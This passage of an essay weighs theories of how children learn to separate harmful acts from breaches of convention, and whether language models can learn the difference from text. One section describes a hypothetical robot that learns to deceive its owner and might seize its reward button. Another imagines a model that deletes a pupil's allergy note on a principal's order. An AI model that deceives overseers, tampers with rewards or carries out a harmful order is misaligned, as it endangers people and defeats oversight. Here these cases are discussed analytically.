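Byrnes has a more speculative theory that is closer to how engineers train machines. He thinks of the brain as running a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns to repeat whatever brings reward and avoid whatever brings punishment. Its inborn reward function makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that one circuit, centered on the hypothalamus, produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a child gets depends on whether the other person seems a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the child.

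| | The other person isn't thinking about the child | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Approval reward: being liked feels good and being blamed feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight feels good |

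Nobody has identified the neurons that would make up this circuit, so the theory rests mostly on how well it fits everyday behavior.

If Byrnes is right, a friend's tears make hitting unattractive to a child, but an enemy's tears reward it. Even with a friend, the child can stop the unpleasant feeling either by no longer hurting the friend or by no longer paying attention. Byrnes thinks people often do the second, by looking away, deciding that the victim is fine or doesn't matter, or coming to see the victim as an enemy. So an inborn dislike of distress may not be enough to teach a child that hitting is wrong. The teachers Nucci and Turiel observed made it harder for a child to look away by getting the victim to tell that child how it felt.

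Byrnes also thinks a thought alone can trigger these rewards. In his example, evolution could build a brain that punishes the sight of a big spider, but it couldn't build in a detector for the belief that one is behind the sofa. Yet people keep worrying about a spider they can't see. If only the sight were punishing, they would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and would soon learn that an unseen spider is nothing to worry about. Byrnes infers that the machinery that issues rewards itself learns to respond to related thoughts, so that believing a spider is nearby brings real punishment. In the same way, a girl could feel bad about a friend she hurt yesterday, or proud when she imagines her friends seeing her share.

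This makes approval reward a plausible reason to care about harmless conventions. If a child's friends think pajamas at school are babyish, wearing them feels bad whether or not a teacher has made a rule. Choosing the right clothes feels good even when the child is alone, because the child can imagine what the friends would think. Byrnes guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day. He thinks people mostly pick up norms from those they like or admire, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. In Blair's account, by contrast, children follow conventions to avoid angering people who outrank them.

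Together, sympathy and approval would produce something like Turiel's distinction. Hitting a friend goes against both, while wearing pajamas goes against approval alone. If people's opinions change, wearing pajamas can become fine, but hitting a friend still hurts the friend. Approval reward could also blur the distinction. A child with one teacher's permission can still imagine what everybody else would think, and if everyone she admires condemns a harmless act, she may well feel that no authority could make it all right.

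It is less clear that approval reward explains why people enforce conventions on others. Byrnes suggests that we criticize someone's clothes so that our friends will associate us with the right style. A reader of his posts objected that this works only if people already take criticism as a sign of what the critic values. Byrnes replied that such criticism starts in ordinary conflicts, as when Alice gets angry because she wants pizza and her sister is pushing for sushi. Once people have seen enough of these quarrels to learn that anger shows what someone cares about, getting angry about someone's jeans can impress a friend who likes a different kind. The preschoolers whom Nucci and Turiel observed hardly ever enforced conventions on others, though they may have left that to the teacher in the room.

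### The robot and the secret button

Byrnes thinks that ordinary reward training wouldn't give a machine anything like this pride in following rules. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed it obeying a rule, such as not tracking mud onto the carpet, Byrnes says the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rule, and would be ready to deceive its owner. He doesn't think it would come to value clean carpets or take pride in being well behaved.

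On Byrnes's account, a learner comes to want whatever it was thinking of just before a reward, but keeps the desire only if it goes on predicting reward. The robot gets no reward for wiping its wheels when nobody is watching, and loses nothing by leaving mud in an empty room if it cleans up before its owner comes home. A desire to be seen keeping the carpet clean therefore predicts reward better than a desire to keep it clean, and is more likely to last. The owner has to press the button secretly because a robot that knew about the button would come to want it pressed, and might eventually seize it.

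A child with approval reward, by contrast, finds the thought of a parent's disappointment unpleasant even when the parent is out. Byrnes expects this to make people less likely to break a rule when they are sure of not getting caught, though perhaps only slightly, and he lists reasons why they may break it anyway.

The robot is an imperfect model of post-training, where a grader typically scores every answer that the training algorithm uses. If no answer goes unobserved, the goal of following the rule and the goal of being seen to follow it lead to the same scores, except when the grader makes a mistake, such as giving a high score to an answer whose harm is well hidden. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about what a model learns from a grader's errors, but it doesn't show that every system trained on scores will end up with only the goal of looking good.

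### When the caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated what happens to learned behavior when social reward stops. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, and a simulated caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. Each step forward carried a small penalty. The agent learned the task, but after 6,000 rounds the caregiver left and the agent's success quickly fell to zero. This is to be expected, because the agent was still learning and moving now brought only penalties.

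A second agent had an additional neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied its own after the caregiver left. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also learned to cope with five using its internal rewards, and did about as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards.

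But the internal model had to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second agent's way, and the first had to move it. Here too, only the agent with an internal model kept helping once the caregiver had gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow that people get from being kind.

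The comparison with kindness is generous, because the helper's reward came from the caregiver's interest in where the second agent ended up, and the second agent had no feelings for the helper to respond to. If the caregiver had rewarded leaving the boulder in place, the same network would presumably have learned that just as well. The simulations show how a learner can keep its caregiver's values, but an internal copy of the caregiver's rewards doesn't separate rules about harm from rules about pajamas unless the original rewards already do.

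### Models that already behave as if they cared

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their internal model resembles the reward model that developers train on human ratings. But a language model in use differs from the agent that lost its caregiver because developers usually fix the model's parameters before releasing it. It therefore can't unlearn its refusal to help someone hit a classmate when raters stop scoring its answers. The simulations included an agent whose parameters were also frozen, after training with one obstacle. It managed some of the harder grids with five, but did worse than the agent that kept learning from internal rewards.

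Byrnes's claim that desires disappear without reward is about brains, which keep learning throughout life, and he himself contrasts them with models whose parameters are fixed after training. Fixed parameters prevent unlearning, but they don't ensure that the model learned to avoid harm in the first place. They would preserve a habit of looking good to raters just as well.

Byrnes also grants that today's language models behave, at least to some extent, as if they had approval reward. The models learned mainly by imitating people, nearly all of whom have approval reward, so they imitate its effects too. He doesn't take a side on whether this behavior would last as language models become more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede less, and say that an AI doesn't have a trait just because it imitates it.

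Byrnes is still pessimistic because he doesn't expect the most powerful future systems to be language models. He thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that greater abilities will have to come from agents that plan and learn by reinforcement. His example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. He describes it as a ruthless maximizer within its game. An agent like that wouldn't pick up approval reward from human text. Programmers would have to write approval reward into the reward function, and the reward functions researchers use now almost always score what an agent does, not what it is thinking.

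Many of his readers dispute his prediction about the limits of imitation and expect language models to go much further than he predicts. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on that prediction. The more of a language model's behavior comes from rewards for solving problems that a program can check, the less reassuring it is that the model began by imitating people.

Byrnes asks whether programmers could deliberately build sympathy and approval into a machine. Nobody yet knows how. Researchers haven't worked out in detail how these work in people, and an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Competition might also discourage companies from trying. Byrnes strongly doubts that approval reward would work in a very powerful AI even if somebody built it in, though he says he has no proof that it wouldn't.

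## The view that text already carries the distinction

Many American schools hold a pajama day, when the principal suspends the dress code, but no school has a day when hitting is allowed. Someone who had never been hit, or been bothered by anyone else's crying, could learn from school newsletters that a principal can lift the first rule but not the second.

Social domain theory traces the distinction to experience with victims, and Blair and Byrnes trace it to an inborn dislike of distress. A language model has neither, but it learns from the writing of people who already draw the distinction, and it may be able to learn it from them, however they acquired it.

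### What a predictor gains from the difference

People write about the two kinds of rule in different ways. Someone who explains why hitting is wrong usually mentions the person who got hurt, while someone who defends a dress code mentions custom or the rule itself. The exceptions differ too. A host can waive a dress code, but a punch in boxing is acceptable mostly because the other boxer agreed to the fight. Novels, memoirs and court reports also describe the distress of injured people at length, but rarely describe anyone suffering because someone else broke a dress code.

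A model that tracks these differences predicts text better. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a corpus contains equal numbers of stories in which a teacher allows pajamas and stories in which a teacher allows hitting. "Nobody minded" comes next in 80 percent of the pajama stories and 10 percent of the hitting stories. A model that treats both acts only as things the teacher allowed can do no better than predict "nobody minded" with 45 percent probability in both cases, for an average penalty of about 0.69. A model that tells the two apart can predict 80 percent and 10 percent, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.41. Because training reduces this penalty, it pushes the model toward telling the two acts apart.

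This doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything about harm. It could memorize a list of acts that teachers can allow, or go by how angry people get. But a list doesn't help with acts that are rare or absent in its training text, and anger is a poor guide. A guest who wears a swimsuit to a funeral may shock people more than one who pinches a child, even though the family could have permitted the swimsuit but not the pinch. With enough varied text, whether anyone gets hurt is probably a better predictor than either shortcut.

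The model would learn the distinction as adults draw it, which is messier than Turiel's version. Kelly and colleagues found that many people excuse harm that a captain orders or a teacher thinks necessary, and a good predictor of human writing would learn that they do.

### How far a rule reaches

A learner also has to infer a general rule from particular scoldings, and people rarely say how far a rule extends. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols, the philosopher who objected to Blair's theory, explains this step as the same kind of statistical inference people use to learn about anything else. He relies on the size principle, which he, Kumar and colleagues borrowed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) from research on how children learn words. Under this principle, if several hypotheses fit the evidence and each is contained in the next, the smallest is the most probable, other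 things being equal.

May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce this result, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as a ten-sided one.

The same reasoning works for pajamas. In this illustration, there are four places (a classroom, a school trip, home and the park), and in each an adult either has or hasn't given permission, which makes eight settings. A narrow rule forbids pajamas in the classroom and on school trips unless the teacher allows them, so it covers two of the eight. A wide rule forbids pajamas everywhere, whatever adults say, so it covers all eight. The learner hears about three breaches, all in the two settings that the narrow rule covers.

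Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, give the probability of the evidence under each rule as (1/size)^n, where size is how much the rule covers and n is the number of observed breaches. This assumes that the breaches are a random sample of the acts the rule forbids.

- Under the narrow rule, the probability is (1/2)^3, or 1 in 8.
- Under the wide rule, it is (1/8)^3, or 1 in 512.

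The evidence therefore favors the narrow rule by 64 to 1, even though nobody told the learner that pajamas are fine at home. A learner who began with no preference should now be about 98 percent sure of the narrow rule, and one who began by favoring the wide rule 10 to 1 should now favor the narrow one by 6.4 to 1.

For hitting, the learner hears people condemn breaches in all eight settings, including those where an adult had given permission. Under the narrow rule, a breach at home has zero probability, so a single one is enough to eliminate that rule, unless the person who objected was mistaken. That leaves only the wide rule, which yields the moral pattern of answers to Turiel's questions about permission and other places.

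Scope alone doesn't tell the learner why hitting is wrong, since a community can also condemn a harmless act wherever it occurs. But learners can form expectations about classes of rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, because most of the rules they know are like that. Similarly, a learner could notice that rules about acts with victims tend to have wide scope, and expect the next such rule to have wide scope too.

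Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from one group, were each said to be breaking the rule, then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. Another group of 120 children, aged five to eight, did the task over video calls. The table shows how often people extended the rule to the other group, and how often a learner using the formula with no initial preference would have done so.

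| Share of islanders in the group that broke the rule | Formula | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less, and they favored wide rules more than the formula does. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward wide rules. But a fixed bias wouldn't fit the adults' answers, because it would have to be about 240 to 1 in the top row and about 2 to 1 in the bottom one. Seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody. That makes it harder for the size principle to explain the moral/conventional distinction, because many children draw that distinction by four or five, before they seem to use the principle reliably. The ribbons also harmed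 nobody, so the experiment shows how people work out whom a rule covers, not how they separate harm from convention.

Nichols has another explanation that applies more directly to pajamas. May illustrates it with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can conclude that both are right for their own hemisphere. Similarly, if people disagree about wearing pajamas to school but agree about stealing, a learner can infer that the pajama rule is local and the rule against stealing is universal. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a claim was universally true. A language model's corpus contains the customs of thousands of places, so the model has far more of this evidence than a four-year-old, who may know only one preschool.

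Consensus is only a rough guide to harm, though. People disagree about spanking, which hurts, and people in many communities agree that certain acts are wrong even though they hurt nobody. A learner who relied on agreement alone would misclassify both.

### Feeling bad or believing that someone is hurt

Nichols used to give emotion a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2002 that people learn rules of both kinds from others, and that the rules backed by strong feeling are the ones they treat as independent of authority. To test this, he asked participants about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. They treated the spitting much like hitting, even if the host had allowed it, but the reasons they gave were about disgust, not harm.

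Edward Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and also asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly, which Nichols had not asked. Seventy-one percent of participants said it had, and they were more likely than the rest to object even with the host's permission. When the researchers measured disgust sensitivity two weeks before the main task, it no longer predicted whether participants would still object if local norms accepted the spitting.

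If the distinction depends on a belief that somebody is hurt, that helps the case for text, because people can get such beliefs from reading. But Royzman and his colleagues interpreted their results differently. They suggested that an inborn prohibition on harming others gives the harm rules people learn their special status. Nichols doesn't claim that a learner without emotions would be morally normal. May still considers emotions essential to normal moral thinking in humans, although he no longer relies on them to explain how people learn the rules.

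### What children learn by being told

*Anthropologist in the Crib?* (Dore, Lillard and Jaswal, 2014) reviews *Trusting What You're Told*, a book by the Harvard psychologist Paul Harris. Harris argues that psychologists have exaggerated how much children find out for themselves. No child discovers by experiment that germs cause disease, for example. He thinks children are more like anthropologists, who ask the locals and try to fit in, than like the little scientists Piaget's followers often describe.

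Children are fairly careful about whom they believe. In the standard experiment, two people give a child conflicting information, such as different names for a new object, and the child decides who is right. Children prefer familiar people to strangers, people who have been accurate before to people who haven't, and a group that agrees to a lone dissenter. These preferences protect them from some mistakes, but Harris argues that they lead children to believe what their culture accepts, including that Santa Claus exists.

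His best example for morality is children who become vegetarian in families that eat meat. Cognition and Culture's *Meat-eating in the eyes of young vegetarians* describes a study of these children that Harris and Karen Hussar published in 2010. Most of the reasons the children gave were about the suffering of animals, and they gave such reasons more often than children from vegetarian families did. They had learned about that suffering from what other people told them. Preschoolers in Smetana's 1985 study also judged a made-up act wrong when a teacher merely told them that it had upset another child.

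Yet the young vegetarians didn't condemn other people for eating meat unless those people had promised not to. Harris suggests this is because they know they are in a minority, which fits Nichols's idea that people take disagreement as a sign that a rule isn't universal. (They may also have answered by society's standards instead of their own.) So someone can learn from others that an act causes suffering, and care about that suffering, without concluding that the act is wrong for everyone.

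Li notes in a dissertation that many psychologists doubt that testimony matters much to morality. Some philosophers hold that it can't give a person moral understanding. Partington and colleagues cite a study of family conversations in which parents rarely explained moral rules to young children and mostly said things like "no" or "don't". A language model has an advantage here, because it gets far more explanation than any toddler hears. But the vegetarian children, like those in the puppet experiment, had already felt pain themselves. Harris's evidence therefore shows that words can extend a child's concern to new victims, but it doesn't show that words could have produced that concern.

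In an early attempt to compare the two kinds of learner directly, the psychologist Hyemin Han wrote in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) that training a language model resembles human learning because both are roughly Bayesian, meaning the learner starts with prior beliefs and revises them as examples and instructions come in. He gave ChatGPT a test of moral reasoning with three dilemmas, including one about a man who considers stealing a drug. It chose reasons based on general moral principles, rather than self-interest or existing norms, about 46 percent of the time, a little below the median of 50 percent for 1,596 undergraduates. When Han had it draw lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, it gave a different answer about whether to report an escaped prisoner to the police.

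Han admitted that it was controversial whether such a system could be a moral agent. His comparison is also very general. People and models might both be roughly Bayesian about other subjects, such as the weather, so the comparison gives no particular reason to think that they learn the same things about harm. May suggests a more demanding comparison. He says that if an AI failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that might count against Nichols's theory. Today's language models don't provide this test, because they read far more than a child hears and aren't scolded while playing with others, as children are.

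### Biased text and imitated drunkenness

Text records what people chose to write about harm, and those who suffered it often had no chance to write. *BERT has a Moral Compass*, a 2019 paper on an early language model from Google, warns more generally that systems trained on human language carry over historical prejudices, such as the idea that women are less qualified for prestigious jobs.

The size principle could make this worse. If a learner hears only about thefts from members of one community, it will confine the rule against stealing to that community, by the same arithmetic that confined the pajama rule to school. Partington and colleagues mention an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti held such a rule, thinking it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A model trained only on the letters of slave owners might rationally conclude that the rule against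 whipping people did not cover enslaved people.

One reply is that children have the same problem. A child in a slave-owning family heard mostly the owners' side, while a modern corpus also includes memoirs by people who escaped slavery. Besides, a learner can be wrong about whom a rule protects and still treat it as a rule about harm. So the objection gives good reason to doubt that a model's moral views are correct, but less reason to doubt that it can tell harm from convention.

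Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty in a footnote on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. By the same reasoning, a model that writes like someone who cares about victims needn't care about them.

How much this proves depends on what the model is imitating. Producing slurred text doesn't make a model drunk, because drunkenness is a state of the body. But a program that imitates an accountant well enough to get every sum right has done the sums. Knowing that a principal can allow pajamas but not hitting seems more like arithmetic, because a learner who reliably gives the right answers in new cases knows most of what there is to know. Caring that somebody is crying may well be more like drunkenness. A model might understand distress without feeling it, as a sober bartender can judge very accurately how drunk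 a customer is. So the footnote is a weak objection to the claim that text can teach the distinction, but a strong objection to the claim that text can make a model care about it.

### Labelling, judging and acting

People who say that a model has learned the distinction may only mean that it can label acts correctly, calling hitting a moral transgression and pajamas a conventional one. Text makes this easy, since a large corpus is likely to include psychology textbooks that explain Turiel's examples. Some evidence also suggests that models separate moral categories internally. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports distinct but related representations of matters such as harm and authority, arranged in a way that reflected the statistics of the corpus. But a student can learn to label the acts in an evening without ever thinking about the distinction afterward.

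A stronger claim is that a model uses the distinction when it judges a case nobody has labelled. Suppose a story says that the head of a summer camp lets the older children "fep" the younger ones, and mentions in passing that the younger ones have started crying at bedtime. A model that uses the distinction should not treat the head's permission as settling whether fepping is all right, but one that has only learned that words like "hit" go with "wrong" may do so. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem in 14 models. It tests whether the parts that affect moral answers matter more for moral questions than for other questions about norms, and whether this depends on having a moral word in the prompt.

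Acting on the distinction is even harder. Suppose a school lets a model handle its email and records. The principal tells it to ignore the school's style guide and to delete a note about a pupil's nut allergy because the paperwork is a nuisance. The principal can waive the style guide, but deleting the note would endanger the pupil even with his permission. A model could explain this difference correctly when asked and still delete the note.

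The argument from text is weakest on whether a model will act on the distinction. Human writing is full of people who know that hurting someone is wrong and do it anyway, and a model that predicts text well can imitate them as readily as it imitates kind people. Post-training largely determines which of the two the finished assistant resembles.

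## Do people need pain, distress or playmates to tell harm from convention?

If children learn what harm is by getting hurt, someone who has never felt pain should have trouble telling a harmful act, like hitting, from a breach of convention, like wearing pajamas to school. If they need an inborn dislike of other people's distress, someone without it should have the same trouble. If they can learn the difference from what people tell them, lacking either should matter little. Researchers can't ethically raise children without pain or playmates to find out, but they have studied several groups of people who lack one of these things or have much less of it.

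### People who cannot feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, don't feel pain from a burn or a broken bone. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested how well such patients understand other people's pain. The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions much as other people did, and they recognized pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they gave lower and more varied ratings than other people and were less upset.

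A girl with this condition would therefore probably know that the boy with the truck was in pain if he cried, or if someone had told her that punches hurt. She might underestimate the pain of a boy who didn't show it. She would probably underestimate it less if she were more empathic, because the more empathic patients gave higher pain ratings. Empathy and ratings were not linked in the comparison group, perhaps because those people could draw on their own memories of pain.

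Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of such patients in a 2009 study. The British Psychological Society reported that the comparison group seemed to simulate the pain they saw in a more bodily way. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that the patients made up for the missing bodily simulation by working out how the other person felt.

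The patients also showed activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex, two brain areas that normally respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. This activity may reflect shared feeling, but *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that these areas respond to anything important, painful or not. The brains of people who have never felt pain may also have developed differently, which would make it risky to generalize from them.

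Still, the 2006 results are good evidence that a learner can discover that hitting hurts people without ever having felt the pain of being hit. They are weaker evidence about the moral/conventional distinction, because Danziger's team asked how much things hurt, not whether a teacher could allow them. The patients had also presumably felt fear, loneliness and disappointment, so they knew what it was like to want something to stop.

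### Judging harm without tears

Heiphetz and Young (2014), in *A social cognitive developmental perspective on moral judgment*, argue that a victim's distress can prompt a moral judgment but that people often make one without it. They cite an experiment in which two-year-olds showed more concern for an adult after someone had taken or destroyed her belongings, even though she didn't look upset. They also cite experiments in which babies preferred a shape that helped another shape up a hill to one that got in its way, although the shapes had no expressions. But when ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of babies, the babies showed no preference for the helper.

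Studies of preschoolers give clearer results. In *The Role of Victims' Emotions in Preschoolers' Moral Judgments* (2012), Weisberg and Leslie asked 72 preschoolers to judge acts directed at characters who differed in whether they could feel hurt and whether they cried. Only the kind of act affected the children's judgments. In a second study, with 37 children and stories that also included breaches of convention, the kind of transgression again mattered most. *When Victims Don't Cry* also found that most participants condemned the act regardless of how the victim responded.

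The result about characters who couldn't feel hurt is a problem for Turiel's account as well as Blair's. A child who objects to hitting something that can't be hurt may be following a rule against hitting rather than thinking about harm. She may also not have believed the experimenter, since small children easily imagine that toys have feelings. Even adults seem to rely partly on rules when they judge harm. Heiphetz and Young describe an experiment in which participants read about Alice, who finds her sister's pajamas and either shreds them or wears them to school. Adults were slower to condemn acts like the shredding when they had to imagine that no rule forbade them.

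All of this is compatible with Blair's theory, which predicts that children who learn to object to harm by seeing victims cry will also object when nobody cries. A four-year-old who condemns an injury when the victim doesn't cry may have learned to do so at two from victims who did. Heiphetz and Young show that people can make these judgments without seeing distress, but not that they can learn to make them without it.

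*Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes an experiment that looked for signs of feeling in people watching a wrong that caused no visible distress. It measured their pupils, which widen when people are aroused. Thirty-two three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 university students watched a video of two women drawing pictures or shaping clay. In one version, a woman started to destroy the other's picture or sculpture. In another version, the works belonged to nobody, and the rules of a game required players to tear pictures along a ruler or squash clay with a block, but the woman used her bare hands. The other woman watched without expression, and the video stopped before the damage was complete.

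Participants' pupils widened by about 0.10 millimeters when the woman reached for somebody else's work, but by about 0.01 millimeters when she broke the rule of the game. The difference didn't vary reliably with age. Participants also looked a little longer at the victim than at the bystander in the other version. But the children didn't favor the victim when the experimenter gave them three flowers to share between the two women.

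The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers realized only after designing the experiment that the moral transgression began 12 seconds before the conventional one, so they compared pupil size at different points in the video. A slower measure of arousal, taken after the scene ended, showed no difference. The researchers also didn't check whether the children understood the rule of the game. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with emotion. The experiment gives some reason to think that feeling accompanies the distinction from about age three, but it can't show whether the feeling produces the judgment or follows from it.

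### Crying over a cookie

A child who objects to hair pulling but not to wearing pajamas to school may be objecting only to the crying that hair pulling causes. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, call this the "knee jerk" hypothesis. They point out that it would also explain the children's answers about permission, because hair pulling still hurts when a teacher allows it, while a teacher who allows pajamas shows that she won't be upset to see them.

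Leslie and colleagues tested whether children condemn whatever makes somebody cry. They told 15 four- and five-year-olds a story in which James and Tammy have a cookie each, and the teacher has said that anybody can eat their own cookie. James wants Tammy's as well, and he bursts into tears when she eats it. The children generally thought Tammy had done nothing wrong. They judged her far more favorably than a girl who pulled another girl's hair, even when the teacher had allowed the hair pulling.

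Heiphetz and Young describe a similar experiment with three-year-olds, in which an adult became upset after another adult cut her piece of paper. If the cut had ruined her drawing, the children checked on her and later helped her with a task. They showed much less sympathy if the cut had missed the drawing. When they hadn't seen what happened, they were about as sympathetic as when the drawing was ruined. Three-year-olds therefore seem to assume that someone who is upset has a good reason, unless they see evidence otherwise.

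Blair's mechanism couldn't produce these judgments on its own, which supports Nichols's objection that it would lead people to condemn too much. To excuse Tammy, a child needs some idea of whose cookie it is. Children may get this idea from fighting over toys, as Piaget's view suggests, or from adults who tell them "that's hers". The cookie story can't show which.

Leslie and colleagues also told these stories to 17 autistic children, whose average age was about 12 but whose vocabulary was roughly that of a five-year-old. Each had failed at least one of two standard false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue. In a typical test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If telling harm from convention depended on understanding other people's beliefs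 in this way, these children should have found it hard.

The autistic children didn't find the distinction noticeably harder to draw than the younger children did. On a scale from −1 (not okay) to +1 (okay), hair pulling that the teacher had allowed averaged −0.41 in both groups, while wearing pajamas with permission scored 0. The autistic children also excused Tammy. Blair had reported in 1996 that autistic children drew the distinction whether or not they passed false-belief tests. The result from Leslie and colleagues is less clear-cut than the usual account of Turiel's findings, because permission made both acts more acceptable, by amounts that didn't differ reliably. The study also used only two stories of each type, and only seven of the autistic children were available to hear the second set.

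The autistic children's results are harder to interpret as evidence about distress. Some researchers have found that autistic children respond little to other people's distress, which would mean they also test Blair's theory. Blair thinks they have a normal bodily reaction to distress and struggle only with working out what others are thinking. If he is right, his theory predicts that they will tell harm from convention, so their success doesn't count against it.

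In preschoolers, empathy and an understanding of other minds may partly substitute for each other. Researchers have found that children who better understand that people can hold false beliefs are more likely to think moral rules hold whatever the authorities say. More empathic children are also more likely to think so, but only if their understanding of other minds is weak. How upset children became at someone else's distress made no difference, which is a little surprising if that feeling teaches them which rules are about harm.

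### Offenders who don't mind other people's suffering

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of guilt, and people who have it tend to react weakly to distress in others. Blair's theory therefore implies that they should have trouble with the moral/conventional task. When Blair gave the task to psychopathic offenders in the 1990s, they did have trouble, but unexpectedly, they tended to treat both kinds of act as moral transgressions. They said that even a breach of convention would still be wrong if somebody in charge allowed it. They may have been unable to tell the difference, or they may have condemned everything because they hoped it would help them get released.

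Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues later used a version of the task that forced participants to choose between the two categories, so that nobody could do well by calling every act a moral wrong. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group from outside prison. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy were related to performance, as were other variables, so part of the disorder could still interfere with making the distinction.

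Other researchers tested the idea that psychopaths understand right and wrong normally but fail to regulate their behavior. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, offenders without psychopathy and healthy people. All three groups thought it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than in a more impersonal way, and this similarity fits the idea.

The evidence from these offenders favors the view that people can learn the distinction from others, at least as knowledge. Someone who is hardly troubled by suffering can still learn what other people condemn and the reasons they give. Blair could reply that an adult offender has had decades to learn the expected answers, and that sorting acts into two categories is the easiest part of moral judgment. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so an offender with a high score may have disliked distress enough as a child to begin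 learning the distinction.

Studies of young offenders could help answer this, because young offenders have had less time than adults to learn the acceptable answers. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits do. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age or that adults may be better at giving acceptable answers. Slow maturing would fit the idea that people who are little moved by distress can learn from others to tell harm from convention, but take longer. But aggression could also lead to poor moral reasoning rather than result from it, since a boy who grows up among violent people has reasons to find violence normal.

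### Too little company

The evidence about playmates is the weakest. Piaget thought children need quarrels with equals, but we can't test this by studying maltreated or aggressive children, because neither group lacks such quarrels. A child whose parents hit him has more experience as a victim than most, a neglected child may still have siblings and classmates, and aggressive children have usually had plenty of fights.

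Being mistreated more often doesn't seem to help every child either. Most children get picked on at some point, and some psychologists think this could teach them sympathy. *Peer Victimization and Sympathy Development in Childhood* (2021) reports initial support for the idea among four- and eight-year-olds, but only for those who can manage their own emotions well. That makes sense, because a child overwhelmed by her own misery has little attention left for anybody else's. But the researchers studied each child at a single point in time, so they can't rule out that sympathetic children get picked on more. Sympathy is also different from knowing which acts a teacher can permit.

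### Aliens who fill the forest with cotton balls

Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, tested how what children are told affects their moral judgments when they see no victim. They showed 120 seven-year-olds from the Boston area 12 pictures of aliens doing odd but apparently harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. The children said whether each act was "wrong" or "OK".

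Some of the children heard that each act was disgusting, and others that it was angering and irritating. In both groups, the odds that a child would call an act wrong were about three times as high as among children who heard no comment. Another group also heard no comment, but sat in a room that the researchers had sprayed with an artificial fart smell. They noticed the smell, but it had no reliable effect on their judgments, so being told that an act was disgusting made more difference than feeling disgusted.

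In a second experiment, the experimenter told 30 other children, without appealing to emotion, that an act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the aliens who did it, or was weird. These children condemned seven of the 12 acts on average, compared with about four and a half for those who had heard about disgust or anger. Claims about harm or unfairness to others had the strongest effect at first. The claims didn't have to be plausible. The children were about as willing to believe that aliens hurt others by painting their faces white as by filling the forest with cotton balls.

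About three months later, 28 of the children judged the pictures again for an experimenter they hadn't met, who gave no reasons. They now condemned only about four of the acts. This was still more than the uninstructed children in the first experiment had condemned, but Rottman and colleagues treat that comparison with caution because it is between two separate samples. At this follow-up, claims about harm to others were no longer more effective than the other claims.

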